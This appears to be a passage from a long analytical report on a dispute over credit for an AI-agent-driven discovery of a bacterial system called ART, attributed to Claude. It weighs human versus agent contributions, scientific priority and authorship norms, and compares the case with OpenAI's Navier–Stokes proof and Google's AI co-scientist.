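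Engineers usually call a system autonomous if it runs without anyone stepping in. The search meets that definition because, according to the technical report, nobody intervened while it ran. But people chose the question and judged which answer was worth months in the laboratory. A reader who learns that Claude "autonomously discovered" something may think Claude did those things too.

Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin, whose laboratory has mined DNA from environmental samples for CRISPR-related systems, said that AI systems "are really good at grunt work when orchestrated by experts in the field", according to Recul. He noted that four of the six authors are senior molecular biologists, presumably Yoon, Athukoralage, Perry and Durrant. Athukoralage, for example, had earlier studied how viruses disable one kind of CRISPR defence.

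The author list shows that the team had the expertise, but not when they used it. If the experts left the agents alone during the search, they still contributed a lot by picking a promising family of enzymes and setting up the work beforehand, and by recognising a good result afterwards. That is different from telling an agent to look at the repeats.

"Grunt work" fits most of the search. According to 张, Anthropic itself describes the AI's part as retrieving data, screening candidates and organising hypotheses. Finkelstein could probably accept that list. Reading the odd stretch of DNA and deciding to pursue it is harder to call grunt work. That was one moment in 949 sessions, and Anthropic's case for autonomy depends heavily on it.

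Gustavo Sudre of King's College London thinks the change is real. According to Recul, he says that an agent took a broad direction and then judged for itself what mattered in the data. He also says that most of the work is in getting from an "interesting pattern" to "useful knowledge". He agrees with Harrington about what remains to be done but gives the agent more credit for its work so far.

Mestre objects that the search drew on considerably more prior knowledge and involved more human direction than "autonomous discovery" implies. Any scientist draws on prior knowledge. A young biologist who has read about retrons and then finds a new system in a database has worked independently in every normal sense. Prior knowledge would undermine the claim only if it included ART itself, which is again the question about his data. Human direction is the better objection, and it can be checked against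 the individual decisions.

| Decision | Who made it | Basis for saying so |
|---|---|---|
| To search among RTs | People | Yoon and colleagues say they chose them as a test case |
| To use a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters | People | Published descriptions of the brief |
| How to word the prompt and build the harness | People | Anthropic's account |
| Which genes near the RTs might be partners | Agents | Technical report |
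| To read the DNA beside one unusual RT and pursue the repeats | An agent | Session logs, as Yoon and colleagues describe them |
| Which 19 systems to write up | Agents | Technical report |
| Which report to follow up in the laboratory | People | Anthropic's account |
| What further analysis and experiments to do | People | Technical report |

A rough way to compare these contributions is to count how many times each side halved the number of possibilities. People specified the enzyme family, which cut 1.9 billion clusters to 200,000 RTs, or about 13 halvings. The agents cut those 200,000 RTs to 19 reports, which is another 13. People then picked one of the 19 reports, which is about four more. By this count, the agents did a little over 40% of the narrowing.

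The count doesn't measure difficulty. Naming a family of enzymes takes a few seconds, and many biologists would have suggested RTs, while the agents' 13 halvings took 21.5 hours and a lot of judgement. But a poor choice of family would have ruined the search. Even with equal care, the agents might have produced 19 reports that interested nobody.

The last human choice also makes it harder to assess the agents' judgement. Suppose each report had only a 10% chance of describing something that would excite an expert. The chance that at least one of the 19 would do so is 1 − 0.9¹⁹, or about 86%. We should therefore expect an exciting system even from agents that are usually wrong, provided that good biologists read their reports. If most of the other reports were also promising, Sudre's remark about the agent's judgement would be much better supported.

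Each side relies on evidence that outsiders have not fully examined. Anthropic relies mainly on session logs, which it holds, and on its own description of the prompt. Finkelstein draws inferences from the authors' careers and from general experience with these systems, and Mestre from how closely the result resembles his own work. Neither Finkelstein nor Mestre has pointed to an instruction that steered the agents to ART. On the published evidence, the claim that an agent noticed the array without a specific hint is fairly strong. The broader claim that Claude made the discovery with "only high-level direction" leaves out too much of what came before and after.

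The announcement, which far more people read than the technical report, says that Claude "autonomously discovered" the system. Yoon and colleagues worded the report better, concluding that language models can "autonomously detect anomalies" and drive analyses that "initiate biological discoveries". That wording leaves the function, the mechanism and any use to later work, as Harrington would want.

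Researchers could test how much the experts' orchestration matters by giving the same agents and database to several teams, some experienced in RTs and some with only general training in biology, and having each team write its own prompt. Specialists would then grade the reports without knowing which team produced each one. If the less experienced teams did about as well, Finkelstein would be wrong about this kind of search. If their reports were much worse, the prompt and setup would contain more expertise than "high-level direction" suggests.

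### The October preprint

According to Recul, Anthropic's bioRxiv preprint of 11 October describes the same survey as the September report. The preprint's identifier includes the date 5 October, so the authors probably submitted it before CNN published Engelhart and Finkelstein's comments, but well after Harrington's post and Mestre's complaint.

bioRxiv checks that preprints are genuine biology and pose no obvious danger, but it does not ask experts to judge the methods or conclusions, so posting there does not settle whether the claims are right. Journal reviewers could ask for details that a press announcement can omit, such as the full prompt, the other reports, or a comparison with an ordinary repeat-finding program. They might also ask the authors to defend the word "autonomous".

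The preprint gives biologists a stable version to criticise. bioRxiv keeps earlier versions when authors revise a paper, so anyone can check whether a claim has become weaker. A company can edit its web page without leaving readers such a record.

Other laboratories don't need Anthropic's permission to work on ART. The sequences are in public databases, and companies will synthesise the DNA to order. The laboratories that discovered how DRT2 works are well placed to study ART, and so is Mestre's group if it has studied the same enzymes for four years. A rival group might be the first to show what ART does.

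If somebody finds a function, ART will look more important than it did in September, much as the repeats Ishino's group could not explain look more important now. Finding one would not make the original announcement more accurate. Harrington argued that working out the function is the real discovery, and the credit for that would go to whoever did it.

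## Credit for findings that others had made but not published

Scientists normally credit a finding to whoever publishes it first, with or without an explanation. Under that rule, Anthropic has priority for the array and the partner gene, because Mestre agrees that his team had published nothing about them.

### Priority

The sociologist Robert Merton gave the standard explanation of this rule in a series of papers that began in 1942. In his account, scientists who publish a finding let anyone use it and keep only the recognition for having made it, which colleagues give through citations, jobs and prizes. This gives scientists a reason to publish, and to do so quickly. Nobody else can check or build on a result that is kept private, even if it is correct and early.

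Merton also reported in 1961 on 264 cases of independent discovery that he had examined with Elinor Barber. Two scientists or groups made the same discovery in 179 of them, three in 51, and four or more in 34. He concluded that co-discovery is the normal pattern in science. For example, three groups matched CRISPR spacers to phage DNA in 2005, and biologists credit all three.

Unpublished work has occasionally earned a share of the credit. When Alfred Russel Wallace sent Charles Darwin an essay on natural selection in 1858, Darwin had been working on the idea for about twenty years without publishing it. Darwin's friends arranged for the essay to be presented together with extracts from Darwin's writings, including a letter from 1857. They could do this because Darwin had papers that others could date and Wallace's essay was not yet in print. Mestre may have such papers, but Anthropic published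 before anyone compared them with its work.

Losing a race to publish does less harm than many scientists fear. The economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein studied biologists who were working out the same protein structures at the same time. The teams that came second were 2.5% less likely to publish and 18% less likely to appear in a top-ten journal. They received about 20% fewer citations than the winners, or about 44% of the two teams' combined total. Press coverage is divided far less evenly, and in this case the winner, Anthropic, was a company with a large audience of its own.

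Some journals will still consider a finding after another team has published it. Since 2018, *PLOS Biology* has considered papers that confirm or extend a recent finding if they are submitted within six months of the first publication. Its editors argued that a second, independent study is valuable because it confirms the first. Counting from Anthropic's announcement, Mestre's team in Copenhagen would have until 23 March 2027 to submit, and longer if the editors counted from a journal article.

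### Authorship and acknowledgement

Many biology journals follow the recommendations of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE). Under these, an author must have contributed substantially to the design of the work or to its data, helped write or revise the paper, approved the final version and accepted responsibility for it. People who contributed less belong in the acknowledgements. Authors may cite a personal communication, such as an email about an unpublished result, if it contains essential information that is not available from a public source. They should name the person, give the date and get written permission.

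An AI system cannot be an author, because it cannot take responsibility for the work. The ICMJE, the Committee on Publication Ethics and the main publishers all adopted this position in 2023. The human authors are responsible for whatever the system produced, including any plagiarism.

Anthropic's technical report follows this convention by listing six people as its authors, but the company's announcement credits the discovery to Claude. If part of the finding turned out to be Mestre's, the six authors would have to correct the record.

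### If Claude found ART independently

The published evidence somewhat favors this assumption. If it is correct, Anthropic owed Mestre no credit in September, because there was no paper to cite and nobody on the team had learned anything from him. If his group now publishes its findings, later papers on ART should cite them, as they would any other work on the system.

Anthropic has a reason to revise its phrase "appears to be the first to notice," which covers unpublished observations as well as published ones. If Mestre's dated drafts support his account, the accurate wording would be "first to report." Anthropic could say in the next version of the preprint that his group reports having observed the system earlier, without losing priority.

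According to Sabah, Mestre told Anadolu Agency that even if Claude had reached the result entirely without his work, he would call it AI-assisted science rather than a fully autonomous discovery. That objection concerns how Anthropic divides credit between its model and its staff, and resolving it would not give Mestre any credit.

### If the search used Mestre's data without anyone knowing

The ordinary rules cover part of this case. American regulations on federally funded research define plagiarism as taking another person's ideas, processes, results or words without credit, even if no text is copied. Plagiarism counts as misconduct only if it is intentional, knowing or reckless. Under that standard, Anthropic's biologists would not have committed misconduct if they had no idea that Mestre's findings had shaped the model. Once they learned of it, they would owe a correction.

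The size of the correction depends on what the model took from Mestre. If an agent's report repeated his definition of the system, including the partner gene, then he supplied the central idea, and Anthropic should offer him co-authorship, which would require him to help revise the paper and take responsibility for it. At minimum, it should acknowledge him or cite his unpublished results. If his drafts only made the model slightly more interested in RTs beside repeats, co-authorship would be excessive, because scientists often pick up such interests from talks and rarely cite the speaker.

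But the rules assume that one person told another something, and here that assumption fails in several ways:

- Nobody communicated anything to the authors, so they have no conversation to date and no permission to request before publishing.
- If ten groups had discussed similar systems with the model, nobody could divide the credit among them.
- A user who lets a company train on a conversation has given permission for one use of it. Permission to use something is different from giving up credit for it. Scientists routinely cite datasets that anyone may legally use without asking.
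- Editors have not settled how much checking authors owe. A university laboratory that uses Claude cannot search its training data, whereas Anthropic can.

It is reasonable to excuse an ordinary user who could not have known about others' unpublished findings, but harder to excuse a company that made the model, holds the data and puts its own staff's names on the paper. For comparison, peer reviewers must not use what they read in a confidential manuscript for their own research. Journals can enforce that rule against a person who remembers reading the manuscript, but they have no equivalent procedure for a model.

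If an employee had read Mestre's conversations and passed on the idea, that would be knowing use, and the usual rules on misconduct and authorship would apply.

### If specialists already knew

If Shipman meant that many specialists knew the whole combination of RT, partner gene and array, then Mestre and Anthropic both have a weaker claim to special credit, because each would have found something that several laboratories had already seen but nobody had written up.

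Authors do not have to cite common knowledge, but this exemption covers textbook facts, such as that RTs copy RNA into DNA. It does not cover an observation that circulates among a few laboratories, because a newcomer cannot look it up. If ART was known in this way, Anthropic should claim less novelty and cite any talk, thesis or dataset that contained the observation. If a colleague had described the system to one of Anthropic's biologists, the paper should acknowledge that person, who might not be Mestre.

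| Assumption | What Anthropic would owe Mestre | What the rules leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Independent rediscovery | Nothing in September; a citation once he publishes | Whether to mention an unpublished claim that surfaces later |
| Unwitting use of his data | An acknowledgement or citation of unpublished results; an offer of authorship if he supplied the central idea | How to measure a contribution that passed through a model, and how hard to look for one |
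| Already known in the field | Nothing special, unless the knowledge came from him | How widely known an unpublished observation must be before nobody owns it |

### OpenAI and the Navier–Stokes problem

The closest parallel began two weeks before Anthropic announced ART. *Media Monitor* mentions a mathematician, presumably Tristan Buckmaster, who accused OpenAI's models of using some of his work without credit. But Buckmaster wrote that he did not know whether OpenAI had used his data and that he was accusing nobody.

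As Quanta Magazine explains, mathematicians did not know whether solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations always stay well behaved, or whether an infinitely small part of the fluid can become infinitely fast. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for an answer. Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge worked on the problem using the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity, the internal friction of a fluid. They used forcing, in which mathematicians design an outside force that drives the fluid towards breakdown. According to Scientific American, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa first developed this approach.

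These dates combine Buckmaster's public statement with OpenAI's account, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 15 August | Buckmaster and Alpöge show that forced Euler flows can break down |
| 28 August | OpenAI begins training a new internal model |
| 1 September | OpenAI hears a rumour that someone has solved two Millennium Prize problems, and sets its model to work on all the open ones |
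| 3 September | Buckmaster writes to a mathematician at OpenAI about the rumours |
| 5 September | OpenAI's agents find a Navier–Stokes proof, about 88 hours after the first ones started |
| 6 September | OpenAI finishes checking the proof by computer and talks to Buckmaster |
| 7 September | Buckmaster and Alpöge publish their Euler result |
| 8 September | OpenAI publishes its proof |

OpenAI agrees that the rumour prompted its effort and that it later traced the rumour to the two mathematicians. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that the effort cost "millions of dollars" and used about 10,000 agents. The agents wrote roughly 130 billion tokens on Navier–Stokes alone, about 600 times as many as the ART search processed in total.

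It is hard to say how much credit is due for a rumour. This one contained no method and was partly wrong, because the pair had solved the forced Euler problem and had not claimed the full Navier–Stokes problem. But a rival who hears that a famous problem has been solved learns that the answer may be within reach and that the money may be well spent. Buckmaster and Alpöge may well have influenced when OpenAI started without contributing to its proof.

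Buckmaster became suspicious when he learned that OpenAI's proof also used forcing. He called it "a bright red flag" because he knew of almost nobody else working that way, Live Science reports. OpenAI has a fairly good answer, since the official problem comes in four versions and the two that amount to a disproof already allow an outside force. OpenAI says it gave the versions for and against to separate groups of agents, so some would have been free to try forcing anyway. Its agents could also read a stored copy of the internet, which probably included the published work of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. On the Euler equations, the agents reached a different result from the pair's, a breakdown with no outside force.

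OpenAI was at first less categorical about private data than Anthropic was later that month. It said that its researchers and agents had seen none of the pair's work before publication. It could not rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models, though it thought this unlikely. Its later, firmer denial extended to training but covered only the previous two months of Buckmaster's Codex prompts, according to the statement quoted in Smithsonian Magazine. Those months include the August breakthrough but not the earlier part of the roughly year-long project.

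The two sides also disagree about how OpenAI offered to share the credit. OpenAI says it proposed a simultaneous release and a joint announcement that would recognise the pair's priority. Buckmaster says that OpenAI suggested he alone write the paper on its Navier–Stokes result, and that its researcher Sébastien Bubeck wanted Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, left off. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit* reports that Bubeck denies trying to strip Alpöge of credit for his own work and has apologised for one remark. On Buckmaster's account, he would have been the author of a paper about a proof he had not yet seen. He would have had to vouch for work he had taken no part in, which authorship rules are meant to prevent.

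OpenAI eventually recognised the pair's priority on forced Euler and said it would not claim the prize. Smithsonian Magazine described the final credit for Navier–Stokes as uncertain. Buckmaster has given much of his own credit back to Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, and says Martínez-Zoroa deserves a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics.

The priority rule worked in one respect for Buckmaster and Alpöge. They published about twelve hours before OpenAI, so OpenAI could identify which result was theirs. Mestre had worked for four years but had no paper that Anthropic could recognise in the same way.

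A second mathematician, Andreas Thom, raised a complaint closer to Mestre's. In August OpenAI had announced a result on non-sofic groups, a topic in algebra, and acknowledged that it relied heavily on published work by Thom and Gábor Kun. Thom and his colleagues had discussed their research with ChatGPT before then. InternetUA's *Математик Андреас Том просить OpenAI довести, що вона не використала його роботу* (2026), based on a report in The Verge, says Thom noticed a detailed command of methods that were neither the most obvious nor the most promising. He asked OpenAI whether his chats could have been in the training data. By his account, OpenAI's reply addressed only direct access to the chats.

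An odd choice of method is better evidence than a matching result, but Thom's published papers could also explain that choice. Thom also objects that removing a user's name from a conversation does not remove the mathematical idea. This is a serious problem for credit, because de-identification protects privacy by deleting the information needed to acknowledge the user.

### Google's AI co-scientist

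In February 2025 Google presented its AI co-scientist, a set of agents that propose and rank hypotheses. One of its tests involved José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, whose group had spent about a decade on a puzzle about stretches of DNA that spread between bacteria with the help of phages.

These elements, called cf-PICIs, make their own protein shells but not the tails that a phage uses to inject its DNA. Researchers had found the same elements in several bacterial species, which was odd because a phage usually infects only a narrow range of hosts. Penadés's group had worked out that the shells can join with tails from different phages, and that each kind of tail lets the elements enter different bacteria. The group had not published this explanation when it gave the co-scientist the question, and two days later the system produced the same explanation as its top-ranked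 hypothesis.

Penadés was so surprised that he emailed Google to ask whether it had access to his computer. Google said it did not.

In March 2025 *New Scientist* reported a simpler explanation. Penadés's group had published a paper in 2023 showing that these elements steal phage tails, and the co-scientist had received that paper as background. At the time, the researchers thought the elements could take tails only from phages in the same cell. They later found that the elements could also use loose tails outside it. The co-scientist may have overlooked the supposed same-cell limit that had held the researchers back. Penadés said that everything had already been published in separate pieces and that the co-scientist had put them together.

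That is still useful work, since a good hypothesis at the start might have saved the group years. It also shows how a scientist can sincerely believe that an answer was secret when most of it had already been published, some of it under his own name. Mestre's case looks similar because of his 2022 paper on RTs, but the parallel is incomplete because nobody has shown that this paper, or any other publication, contains the ART array.

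| | Navier–Stokes | AI co-scientist | ART |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who had unpublished work | Buckmaster and Alpöge, until 7 September | Penadés's group | Mestre's group, by its account |
| Who set the AI to work | OpenAI, after a rumour | Penadés's group and Google, as a test | Anthropic |
| Nearest published work | The forcing approach of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa | The group's own 2023 paper on phage tails | Earlier surveys that list the RT |
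| Developer's answer on private data | First "cannot rule out", then a denial for the last two months | No access to his computer | No training on any user conversations |
| What happened to the credit | Priority recognised for forced Euler; open for Navier–Stokes | Penadés's group kept the discovery | In dispute |

Credit caused little trouble in the Google case because the scientists were involved from the beginning. They set the question, knew the answer and could publish their experiments alongside the test. Google had no reason to claim the biological discovery, and gained more from having an outside expert confirm that its system had reached the same finding.

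### Proposals and changes

Mathematicians had organised before the dispute in biology began. In June 2026, a working group issued the Leiden Declaration, with recommendations for mathematicians, institutions and policymakers on AI-generated proofs. In September, 25 Fields Medal winners followed with an open letter. Сизов (2026) reports in *Ворожнеча OpenAI з математиками загострюється* that they wrote that companies often rush to announce solutions, without time for a proper write-up or for citing earlier work. They said this raises serious questions about attribution and plagiarism.

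After the ART announcement, Mestre asked for explicit consent, clear rules on how long companies keep conversations, a strict separation between what a model reads while helping a user and what it trains on, and a way to audit which connected services an agent can open, Sabah reported. His proposals all concerned data, and he did not suggest changing the rules of priority. They would have settled most of the questions about his own case. Thom goes further and wants OpenAI to disclose the relevant datasets if it denies having used unpublished research.

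Businesses have acted faster than scientists, and have more bargaining power. The Information's *Anthropic Data Fears Prompt Nvidia, Palantir and Booz Allen to Restrict Model* reported that by mid-September, before the ART dispute, Nvidia, Palantir and Booz Allen Hamilton had begun to demand new guarantees or restrict their use of models. Its later article *Why Biotech and Banks Fear Handing Anthropic Their Data* described similar wariness in biotechnology and finance. It added that Anthropic and OpenAI need more data from these industries to improve their models, so distrust directly hurts both companies. A doctoral student with a personal account has no such bargaining power. The practical advice for such a student is to use an account covered by a university contract, check the training setting and keep unpublished results out of the conversation where possible.

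Before announcing a result, a company could also ask several specialists whether they had already seen it, rather than only searching the literature. Anthropic showed its pre-print to Feng Zhang, but one reviewer cannot know of all the unpublished work in a field. If Anthropic had emailed a few laboratories that study phage RTs, it might have reached Mestre or Shipman. OpenAI contacted its rivals before publishing, but only after completing its proof, and the conversations went badly.

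OpenAI also says it offered to show Buckmaster and Alpöge all its prompts. That is a useful precedent for sharing prompts and session logs with the people most likely to spot a problem, even when a company will not publish them.

### The case against tighter rules

Rewarding publication encourages groups to share their results. They would have less reason to do so if they could wait for a rival's announcement and then claim part of the credit based on private files. Accepting such claims would also attract false ones, which would hurt honest claimants. Mestre's team could have avoided the problem by posting a short preprint about the repeats in 2025, though this might have helped competitors work out the function first.

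Researchers can avoid that risk by establishing the date of a finding without disclosing it. In 1610 Galileo sent other astronomers a scrambled sentence about Saturn and revealed its meaning later, which proved that he had already made the observation. A group today can publish a cryptographic fingerprint of a draft, a short code that anyone can later check against the file. This takes almost no effort and shows that the draft existed by that date. It gives no right to priority, but it would make a dispute like this one much easier to judge.

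AI makes it riskier to delay publishing. Suppose, with invented figures, that a group needs another year to finish a study and that each month there is a 3% chance of someone else reporting the main finding. The group then has about a 31% chance of being beaten to it. If agents raise the monthly chance to 10%, the chance over the year rises to about 72%. Groups may respond by publishing earlier, which would be good for science, or, as Сизов fears, by telling colleagues less. AI companies can now spend tens of millions of dollars to overtake researchers whose approach looks promising, which gives those researchers a reason to hide it.

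Mandatory searches and disclosure also have drawbacks. Asking rival laboratories about an unpublished finding reveals it to them, and they might rush out a paper. Logs can contain confidential material, and a search as large as OpenAI's produces more text than any reviewer could read. Small academic groups use AI agents too, and a rule written with Anthropic in mind could burden them far more than it would burden a company with lawyers. Human scientists do not have to publish a record of every seminar that influenced them.

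Those objections are persuasive against a general duty to trace every idea, but less so against a narrow duty for companies that publish research done with their own models. Such a company can search its training data, which a scientist who suspects it cannot do. A journal could require the company to state whether the model was trained on user conversations and, if a named scientist gave good reason for suspicion, to let an independent examiner check. Few papers would need this, and academic users of the same models would be exempt.
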